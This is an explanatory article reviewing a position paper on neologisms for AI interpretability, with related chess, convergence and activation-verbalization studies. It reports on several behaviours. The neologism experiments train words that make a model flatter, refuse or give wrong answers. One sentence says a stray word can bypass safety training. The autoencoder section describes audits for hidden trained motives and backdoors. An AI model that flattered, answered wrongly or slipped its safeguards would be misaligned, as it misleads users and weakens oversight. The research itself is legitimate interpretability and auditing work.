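# "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary": the case for new words between people and AI models

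## The paper and its premise that people and machines have different concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) is a position paper that John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim wrote at Google DeepMind. It is about interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a model gets from its input to its output. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and AI models have different concepts. They conclude that interpretability is a communication problem, best solved by making new words, or neologisms. Each word would name either a human concept that people want to teach a model or a model's concept that people want to learn.

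Kim had argued for a shared language with AI since 2022, in an essay and a conference keynote both titled *Beyond interpretability: developing a language to shape our relationships with AI*. The preprint with Hewitt and Geirhos followed in February 2025, and that July Hewitt and colleagues presented it as a spotlight poster in the position-paper track of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper also includes a proof of concept in which they taught a language model a few new words, a method that can work even if the paper's argument is wrong.

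A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. The network then computes further numbers from the embeddings, layer by layer, until it can predict the next token. These intermediate numbers are its activations. What it computes depends on its parameters, the values that training adjusts. A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed while researchers train something new alongside it. Much interpretability research works on activations. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour towards a trait. Both tools usually start from a concept that people already have a name for, and Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the model's version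 is the same.

### Two overlapping sets

The paper uses "concept" loosely to mean a way of grouping or judging things. Hewitt and colleagues write H for the set of concepts that people have and M for the set that machines have. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains the concepts that both have, M − H those that only machines have, and H − M those that only people have.

"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" explicitly takes it as a premise that people and machines have different sets of concepts, and does not argue for it. Its diagram shows the two sets overlapping, but the paper predicts that even concepts that seem shared, such as sentiment, topic and high-quality code, will turn out to differ on careful inspection.

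Taken literally, that expectation would mean that people and machines share no concepts, so it helps to distinguish a weak reading of the premise from a strong one. On the weak reading, a model's concept of a polite reply covers mostly the same replies as a person's but differs in borderline cases. Two people's concepts can also differ this way, though Hewitt and colleagues think a machine's may differ in ways that another person's would not. On the strong reading, M − H contains concepts with no human counterpart at all. The paper's examples support the weak reading much more than the strong one.

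### Move 37 and the sentiment neuron

In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. Kim used the match as an example in the 2022 keynote, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may have come from a general concept, some pattern on the board that people had not thought of.

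The evidence that move 37 came from a concept people lack is thin. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, but gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won, so a person can play a move that rare. The move's strength doesn't settle the question either. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. Hewitt and colleagues grant that the concept behind move 37 is not yet understood, so any of the three could explain it.

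Their other example, about language, comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether a review was favourable. Applying a simple threshold to that unit classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value made the network write positive or negative reviews, although the negative ones sometimes included a kind sentence. OpenAI called the unit the "sentiment neuron" and acknowledged in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that the model struggles more the less a text resembles a review.

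Hewitt and colleagues would rather label the unit "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Later work supports their caution but also weakens the example. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that removing the neuron barely hurt a classifier and could even improve it, and that 100 random units did better than the neuron alone. The neuron therefore held only part of what the network had learned about sentiment. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in newer language models, a single direction in the activations captures most of the sentiment across a range of tasks.

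All this fits the weak reading, since the machine's concept overlaps heavily with the human one but fails in edge cases. However, the 2017 network was trained only on product reviews, which can explain the failures, and more varied training text might fix them.

### The AlphaZero chess study

The strongest evidence in the paper comes from a chess study by Schut and colleagues, including Kim. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported in 2022 that many human chess concepts could be read off the program's network with probes. Schut and colleagues looked for the remaining concepts, those in M − H.

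AlphaZero combines a network, which rates positions and proposes moves, with a search that plays out possible continuations. Schut and colleagues collected positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, so as to catch ideas that the program had picked up late in its training. In each position they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it rejected. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, they reasoned, the activations along that line should contain more of it. They therefore looked for a vector *v*, a direction in the activations of one layer, that solves

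$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and the rejected line. The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step up to the last, *T*. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v* keeps most entries at zero, so the vector contains little besides the concept.

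The procedure yields many vectors, most of them familiar or useless. Schut and colleagues first filtered them by whether they could be taught. For each vector, they gathered positions that exemplify it and chose as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the best moves. They trained the student on some of these positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

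To test the remaining vectors for novelty, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between top human players. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the raw positions were about equally varied. The researchers kept a vector only if they could always reconstruct it more accurately using directions from AlphaZero's games than using the same number of directions from human games. This removed a further 27.1%. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's own network, so the filter identifies what is missing from the way people play, which is weaker evidence about what is missing from the way they think.

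Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, thanks them by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, different ones for each player, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, with no label or explanation of the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

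| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles spread this way across the concepts implies an ordinary standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero, compared with about seven using the published figures.

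A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The AI experiment used training on random positions as a control, but no second group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's other moves and then took the same puzzles. The players may have learned only to look for odd, slow, un-human moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They think such strong players are less open to this priming because they routinely search for non-obvious ideas, but they cannot say how much it contributed. They also note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and they call the result a proof of concept.

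In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provoking a pawn advance that weakens the opponent's king, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved it directly to e3, the natural developing move. Several moves later, the weakness makes a long-term queen sacrifice work. The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four after it. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. The researchers conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it applies to a position, giving less weight to material and more to space and active pieces.

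Hewitt and colleagues describe the study's concepts as "alien, but learnable". The scores give some support to "learnable", but "alien" seems too strong for familiar ideas ranked in an unfamiliar order. The study also used no new words, because the grandmasters could generalize from examples. AlphaZero is a favourable case for the premise because it learned from no human data, whereas a language model learns from what people have written.

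### Whether scale will close the gap

The first objection Hewitt and colleagues consider is "automatic convergence", the view that models differ from people today but the difference will disappear. In a few years language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing poetry and working code, so the overlap between M and H seems to have grown fast. On this view, larger models with more data will close the remaining gap.

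They first point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in small ways that look meaningless to a person but greatly change a model's output. One irrelevant word in a prompt can cause a serious mistake or bypass a model's safety training, and they expect such cases to persist. They also argue that once machines outperform people, as AlphaGo does in Go and AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, further progress will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts.

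They measure neither claim. A model that a stray word can derail may have an ordinary concept but apply it unreliably. Superhuman performance is ambiguous for the same reason as move 37. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, as Terence Tao and other Fields medallists acknowledged in September 2026 in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. This shows that AI can outperform people, but not, by itself, that it has concepts they lack. The objection has the same weakness, because better poems and code don't by themselves show that models share people's concepts.

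Most measurements of convergence compare models with other models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models grow, they agree more on which items are close together and which are far apart. They proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. In May 2026, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* called the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but noted that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

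How much convergence researchers find between models depends on how they measure it. One common test counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours two models share, and another compares the whole pattern of similarities between items. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected such scores for chance, shared neighbours still increased with model size, but the increase in overall similarity largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can produce this result, and that global convergence therefore remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds convergence in the large-scale structure of relations between items, but this convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on actual distances.

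Even if models agreed fully, it would still be unclear which concepts their internal states stand for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night, neither its behaviour alone nor correlations between models can settle whether it stands for "horse" or for "horse or dimly lit cow". Agreement among models also does not bring them closer to people, since they could all converge on something that people do not share. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) observes that Huh and colleagues touched only briefly on likeness to the human brain.

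*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) directly compares language models with people. It uses 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories, such as birds and furniture, from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how good an example of its category each item was. The researchers grouped the same items by their embeddings in more than 40 language models. The groups matched the human categories fairly well, with a typical best score of about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Within the categories, the match was poor. People find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, but for most models the correlation between such ratings and the closeness of the embeddings was below 0.2.

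Shani and colleagues also report that the models' categories balance detail and compactness more efficiently than human ones. That comparison favours the models because the researchers measured compactness in the models' own embeddings, where the grouping algorithm works by making groups compact. The typicality finding does not have this flaw. It is among the best illustrations of the weak reading, since it shows people and models with roughly the same categories but different rankings of how typical each member is.

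Size did little to improve the match with human categories. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger. This is evidence against the idea that scale alone brings M and H together, but only as measured by embeddings. A model whose embeddings place robins and penguins equally close to "bird" might still answer as people do when asked. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the models' internals, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

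## Why different concepts would call for new words

People can often describe an unfamiliar concept in words they already have, so a difference between human and machine concepts does not by itself mean that we need new words. Hewitt and colleagues use three problems they have encountered as interpretability researchers to argue that this difference does call for new words.

One reason for new words is that a model may group or rate things in its own way, and people need a way to refer to such a concept before they can begin to learn it. Another is that new words let people choose a level of abstraction. Researchers can already inspect every calculation a network performs, which amounts to an exact program of its behaviour, but they still do not understand it. A broad statement, such as that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position, is easy to grasp but gives people too little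 information to control or trust the system.

The remaining problem is confirmation bias. Researchers like finding humanlike properties in models, and they tend to assume that anything resembling safety or sentiment matches the human concept. Hewitt and colleagues ask why safety teams at leading labs were not training models with the concept of safety if earlier work had really located it inside them. The lack of such training is weak evidence of a mismatch, because a method can find the right concept and still train a model less well than more human feedback would.

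They do not set out their argument in numbered steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines have different concepts.
2. To understand and control machines, people must be able to refer to machine concepts and to convey human concepts to machines.
3. An existing word stands for a human concept, so it misleads when people apply it to a machine concept that only resembles the human one.
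4. A description in existing words may be accurate, but it is too long to repeat every time and hard to combine with other words.
5. A new word can be short, free of old associations and easy to combine with the rest of the language.
6. At least some of the concepts in question are within the learner's reach.
7. Therefore, the best way to make progress in interpretability is to make new words.

The premises support the claim that new words are useful, but calling them "best" requires a comparison with other methods, which the paper makes by argument without measuring. The difference in concepts also matters less to the argument than its prominence suggests. Only step 3 really depends on it, since steps 4 and 5 apply to any concept without a short name, including one that people and machines share.

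### What a new word would add

Most obviously, a new word gives people a short way to refer to a concept. Chess players say "fork" when one piece attacks two others at once. They developed such terms over many games and discussions, and their conversations would be very wordy without them. Hewitt and colleagues expect that people who want to understand AlphaZero will need a similar vocabulary. They also point to words that English lacks, such as the Dutch "gezelligheid", a warm, cosy and sometimes friendly feeling in company, and the Korean "jeong", an affection that develops only over time and can mix love with hate. They write that translating "jeong" as "affection" does not do it justice. But these examples also weaken the case for new words. One English sentence gives a stranger a fair first idea of either concept, and the rest comes from experience of the word among people who use it,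 which a new label cannot supply by itself.

A useful word also needs the right level of abstraction. There is no word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table because nobody would need it twice. "Thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost nothing. Words that last fall in between, though some, like "doomscroll", are more precise than others, like "vibe". Hewitt and colleagues compare a word for the chair arrangement to a full account of a network's mechanism, and "thing" to tests that look only at the network's outputs. In ordinary language, use by many speakers weeds out words that are too narrow or too broad. A word that one research team has just trained into a model has not gone through that selection, so the team has to set the level of abstraction itself when it chooses the training examples.

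Against confirmation bias, they recommend a label to warn readers of the difference, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for the sentiment neuron. Warning readers this way is easy and sensible, but it hardly requires a new word, since the subscript only qualifies an old one. Hewitt and colleagues label words the same way in their own experiments, for example "good" with a subscript m, but readers can still slip back to the ordinary meaning.

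Speakers can also combine a finite vocabulary into endlessly many meanings. Hewitt and colleagues think people will need to do this, because they expect no finite list of features to cover everything worth understanding about a model. Their examples are "houseboat" and "courthouse", which a language could not form without a short word for "house". These are odd examples, because speakers have to learn such compounds separately. Nobody can work out from "court" and "house" alone that a courthouse is a place for trials. A phrase like "a very small house" shows the benefit better, since anyone who knows the words understands it at once. Experiments would have to show whether a model can use a newly trained word this flexibly.

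Finally, new words would let people control models through ordinary language. Steering vectors and similar tools act on a model's internals, but anyone who can write a prompt can use a word the model has learned. Suppose "good_m" means what a model rates as a good answer, and this matches what people want except in length. A user could then ask for good_m answers, "but make them short", and easily check the result. Hewitt and colleagues concede that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what really goes on in a model. They count a word as a success if people can communicate something useful with it. By that standard, a word can work well for controlling a model even if its users have little idea what it means.

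The paper acknowledges that having a name for a concept is different from understanding it, and it adds a condition called proximity. The term comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help from an adult or a more capable peer. A successful new word names something in that zone. Hewitt and colleagues note that the chess study taught champions, who were more likely than most people to grasp AlphaZero's concepts.

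The condition that people can learn the concept is reasonable, but it limits the argument where new words seem most necessary. When a machine's concept is very different from human ones, existing words are more likely to miss it, but people are also less likely to be able to learn it under any name. Adversarial examples, which the paper cites as a gap that scale will not close, seem to fail the condition, because Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will never be able to reason about them.

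### Complete maps and exact mechanisms

Some researchers think interpretability needs rigour more than new vocabulary. They want a complete map of a model's features (the patterns it represents) and circuits (the groups of connected parts that carry out each task), with the function of each. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this approach scales badly as models grow, and that even a complete map would not bring understanding. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but that has not been enough to explain how the system works.

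The claim about scale is a forecast that no measurements support. The worm is a good argument against a bare wiring diagram, but the map in this objection would also show what each part does. Its makers would need names for those parts, so they would still need a vocabulary and would face the same choice between old words, long descriptions and new words.

A more radical objection is that people should reject abstraction altogether and seek an exact account of the mechanism, as engineers do when they work backwards from a finished program to its design. Hewitt and colleagues reply that exactness has no obvious stopping point. An analyst could describe layers, circuits, single units, the code, the compiled code, the silicon or the atoms in the silicon, though describing the atoms would presumably not help anyone. They cite Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it depicts,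 which is too detailed to be useful. This reply refutes the extreme view, but it shows only that people need some abstraction, which a diagram or an equation can provide as well as a word can.

Hewitt and colleagues also say that mechanistic research works in only one direction, because it looks for human concepts in machines, while new words carry concepts both ways. This claim is too broad. The chess study found its vectors without starting from human concepts, and researchers who add a steering vector to a model are conveying a concept to it. Their suggestion that the components in a mechanistic account may fail the proximity condition is more convincing, since nobody chose those components with human learners in mind.

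### Whether existing words are enough

The most direct objection is that machine concepts may differ from human ones without calling for new words. People often extend their knowledge by combining words they already have, so researchers would need only a method for turning machine concepts into ordinary descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues largely grant this, agreeing that a description may exist for any concept, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. But they argue that the length is itself an obstacle, since someone who had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one would communicate badly.

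This concession weakens the title's claim. If every concept has a description, people can understand AI with their existing vocabulary, though slowly and clumsily. The case for new words is then that they are shorter and easier to combine, which still matters because people can keep only so much in mind at once. But a word that only abbreviates a description adds no content, since anyone can replace it with the description. A new word adds content only if people or models learn something from examples that no description captures.

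The case for new words therefore depends a good deal on how much of a model's internal state ordinary words can express. Two 2026 studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are relevant to this question, though neither was designed to test whether people need new words.

#### Describing activations in prose

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to turn activations into prose and back. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Both first practise on summaries written by Claude. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward,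 then favours explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. The measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. On three Claude models, the method scored 0.6 to 0.8.

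A few hundred tokens of prose can thus carry most of the variation in an activation. They seem to do this through their ordinary meaning, not a hidden code, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Editing an explanation can also change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The explanations also helped in an auditing exercise in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In 12% to 15% of attempts, an auditor that had the explanations but not the training data uncovered a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without the explanations, it succeeded in less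 than 3%.

The explanations also include made-up details. An explanation for a text on Korean dynastic records included a source that isn't in the text. False claims usually fit the theme of the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust recurring themes more than details and check important findings by other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation, and reading every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

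Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model holds some "unverbalizable" information, which it cannot express in language. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger for some behaviour that someone has trained into a model. The model may be unable to state the trigger even when other tools can detect it. They call this concern speculative and say that it does not appear to have hindered their audits so far. The 20% to 40% of variance that the explanations miss does not measure how much unverbalizable information there is, since imperfect training and the length limit would also leave a gap.

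Condensing the explanations to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially, which gives some support to Hewitt and colleagues' view on brevity. But an activation can hold many concepts at once, so this result is weak evidence about how many words a single concept needs.

#### Reading activations as single words

Two months later, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from single words. For every token in a model's vocabulary, they looked for the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. To find these directions, they measured how a small change in $a_t$, the activation at position $t$ of layer $\ell$, affects $z_s$, the final layer's activation at the same or a later position $s$. They then averaged the result over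 all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial a_t}\right), \quad s \ge t$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts the final layer into token scores gives one vector per token. The averaging separates a general readiness to use a word from the word's role in one particular text. The "J-space" is the set of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these vectors.

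In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the vectors are active at a time. They never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but their influence is much larger. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has "spider" active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

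Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Replacing the J-space part with another item's brought that other item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

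This favours the view that existing words cover many of a model's concepts, at least among those it can report or uses in the intermediate steps of its reasoning. However, the method can find only concepts named by a single token, so it cannot show how many concepts lack such a name. For example, Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as two separate words. Other concepts may be spread so thinly over many tokens that a reader would miss them. Some readouts made no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name or content they failed to recognize. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also does not show how the concepts are related.

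Swapping number words changed the model's answers much less reliably than swapping countries did. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number does not match the word for it. The features outside the J-space mostly handle low-level grammar and bookkeeping, so the variance there is not simply a store of concepts without names.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects outside views that Anthropic invited. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suspect that 25 active words amount to far fewer ideas, because several words can describe facets of one object. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but thinks concepts and tokens are highly unlikely to match one to one. Nanda also reports preliminary evidence that Chinese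 characters for "what does this mean" become active when the model reads ambiguous sentences and affect how it processes those sentences. If so, an existing phrase marks a function inside the model that its dictionary meaning only partly describes.

Even a clear readout of a vector as "fake" indicates only that the model is disposed to use that word. The model may still draw the line between fake and real in a different place than people do. So there is still a case for a warning label, and a practical case for a short word where people refer to a concept often and want to combine it with others. The literal claim that existing words cannot make AI intelligible does not hold, because Hewitt and colleagues concede too much and these two studies explain too much in plain English. Neither study establishes or rules out the narrower possibility that some machine concepts cannot be described at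 all.

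## Teaching a model a new word for a human concept

In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues test their proposal with neologism embedding learning, a method for adding words to a language model. Most of the evidence about the method comes from later work, starting with *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They shortened the name to neologism learning and tried the method on more concepts and a larger model.

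### How the method works

Researchers first add a token to the model's vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, usually copied from an existing word. They then use the token in ordinary prompts, for example by ending a question with "Give me a … answer". For each prompt they collect a chosen response, which shows the concept, and a rejected response, which does not. Finally, they adjust only the new embedding until the model favours the chosen responses when a prompt contains the new word. The word comes to mean whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, because nobody gives the model a definition.

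The training minimizes a quantity called the APO-up loss. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\log p(y_c|x)-\log p(y_r|x))-(\log p_0(y_c|x)-\log p_0(y_r|x))\big]\Big)-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log p(y_c|x)-\log p_0(y_c|x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives a response, and $p_0$ is the probability it gave before training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, so each term is large when the value in its square brackets is very negative and shrinks towards zero as that value grows. The constant $\beta$, which was 0.2 in the first experiments, sets how quickly the term shrinks.

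The first term comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training models on pairs of responses. It decreases as the model comes to prefer the chosen response to the rejected one more strongly than it did originally. Both papers by Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign before the $p_0$ part. This is presumably a misprint, since the standard form has a minus sign and the position paper describes the term as relative to the original ratio.

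The DPO term can fall even while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a family of "anchored" losses to control this, including APO-up. APO-up's second term rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely than it was at the start. In early experiments without this term, Hewitt and colleagues saw both probabilities fall and the model's text degenerate.

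Every parameter except the new embedding stays frozen, so the model computes exactly what it did before unless the prompt contains the new token. Hewitt and colleagues also block the model from producing the token, so the model's possible outputs stay the same.

The method is close to soft prompting, in which researchers adapt a frozen model to a task by training one or more embeddings and putting them in front of every input. Those embeddings don't have to make sense to people or fit into a sentence. A new word is meant for users, who decide when to include it and what to write around it. If it only ever appears in one fixed sentence, it is in practice a one-token soft prompt, so it also has to work in sentences that the training did not include.

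### Length and variety in a small model

The first tests used Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. To control length, Hewitt and colleagues took requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 400-600 words" and replaced "ensure" with a new word. They used 700 instructions from LIMA, a varied collection of questions, and had a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, revise its answers until they met the limit. They used the revised answer as the chosen response and Gemini's first attempt as the rejected one. On new instructions, Gemma never met the limits of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words when the prompt contained "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

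The test measured only length. In one example, the ordinary prompt produced a tiramisu recipe that was 344 words too short, while the new word produced one within the range. The longer recipe lists ladyfingers among its ingredients but never uses them.

Hewitt and colleagues trained another word to make repeated answers more varied. They showed Gemini up to four earlier answers to an instruction and asked for a different one, which became the chosen response, with the answer before it as the rejected one. They then had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9, with one number counting as correct. A random guesser misses with probability 8/9 each time, so the chance of finding the number within ten guesses is

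$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{10}\approx 69\%$$

Guessing uniformly at random among the nine numbers would find the right one within 40 guesses over 99% of the time. Gemma, however, strongly favours 5 and 7. A model that guessed only those two numbers would succeed at most 2/9 (22%) of the time, and Gemma reached only about 20% after 100 guesses.

The new word made the guesses much more varied and success much more likely. The training used general instructions, so the word carried over to a very different task. But Hewitt and colleagues report no comparison with asking for a random number in plain words, or with raising the sampling temperature, which makes any model's output more varied.

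### Seven concepts on a larger model

For the follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues moved to Gemma-3-4B and trained words for seven concepts. A stronger model wrote the chosen responses, following plain instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". To compare concepts with different units, they calculated how much of the gap each word closed:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score with the method}-\text{default score}}{\text{score of the training examples}-\text{default score}}$$

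A method that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that matches the training examples scores 100%. A score above 100% means the model overshot the examples, for instance by writing even shorter answers.

| Concept | Measure | Default | Training examples | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short answers | Words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
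| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery | Judge's score, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | Judge's score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answers | Judge's score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average is 92%, and long answers are the only clear failure. When Hewitt and colleagues trained the words with a loss that only made the chosen responses more likely, without using rejected ones, the average fell to 70% and the figure for long answers fell to 4%.

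All seven concepts have simple English descriptions, and Gemma had very probably learned something about each before the training. The results therefore show that a new word can control a model, but not that it can convey a concept the model lacks.

Five more concepts, including references to islands, payments and streaming, came from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, reading fluently and following the instruction. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. This time Gemma wrote the training examples itself from a plain description of the concept, so the scores allow a fairly direct comparison between new and existing words. Across the five concepts, the new words averaged 1.79, about the same as the plain descriptions at 1.82 and far above the default answers at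 0.11.

### Word or switch

The effect of a word depends on the sentence around it. If the flattery token is a word, and not a switch that turns on flattery wherever it appears, asking for an answer that is "not" flattering should not produce flattery. Hewitt and colleagues tested this on five of their words. Words trained in a single fixed sentence closed 101% of the gap in that sentence and 75% in rephrased requests. For requests with "not", they subtracted the gap closed from 100%, so a switch would have scored about zero. The words scored 76%, although they had never appeared with "not" in training. Requests for two concepts at once were harder, at 52%.

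More varied training made the tokens behave more like words. After training with ten phrasings and six negated ones, the scores rose to 96% for rephrased requests, 89% for requests with "not" and 76% for requests with two concepts. A penalty that kept the embeddings from growing unusually large raised the first two scores further but lowered the third to 54%.

Combining new words worked less well in Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They trained one word for short answers and another for child-friendly ones on Mistral 7B, another open model. The child-friendly word closed 69.2% of the gap alone but only 23.4% when the prompt also contained the word for short answers. The short-answer word weakened less, from 95.5% to 84.5%. In one example, putting "not" before the child-friendly word made an explanation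 more technical, and "anti-" made it more technical still. This suggests that the word does more than switch a style on or off, but it is only one example.

Models may also be able to use learned embeddings grammatically. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes a small Qwen model with learned embeddings for a made-up noun, "wug", and its plural. The model continued a sentence with the singular after "one small" and the plural after "two small". Hewitt and colleagues could not observe this in their tests because they blocked the model from producing new words.

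### Combining several words

In the follow-up's most ambitious test, Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together. One stood for short answers, another for answers with more numbers, and the third for "likely" answers, which Gemini assigns a higher average probability than a reference answer. The third concept is the most interesting in the study because it is easy to define but the definition gives little idea of how to write such an answer. If a model can learn it from examples, the examples add something that a description does not.

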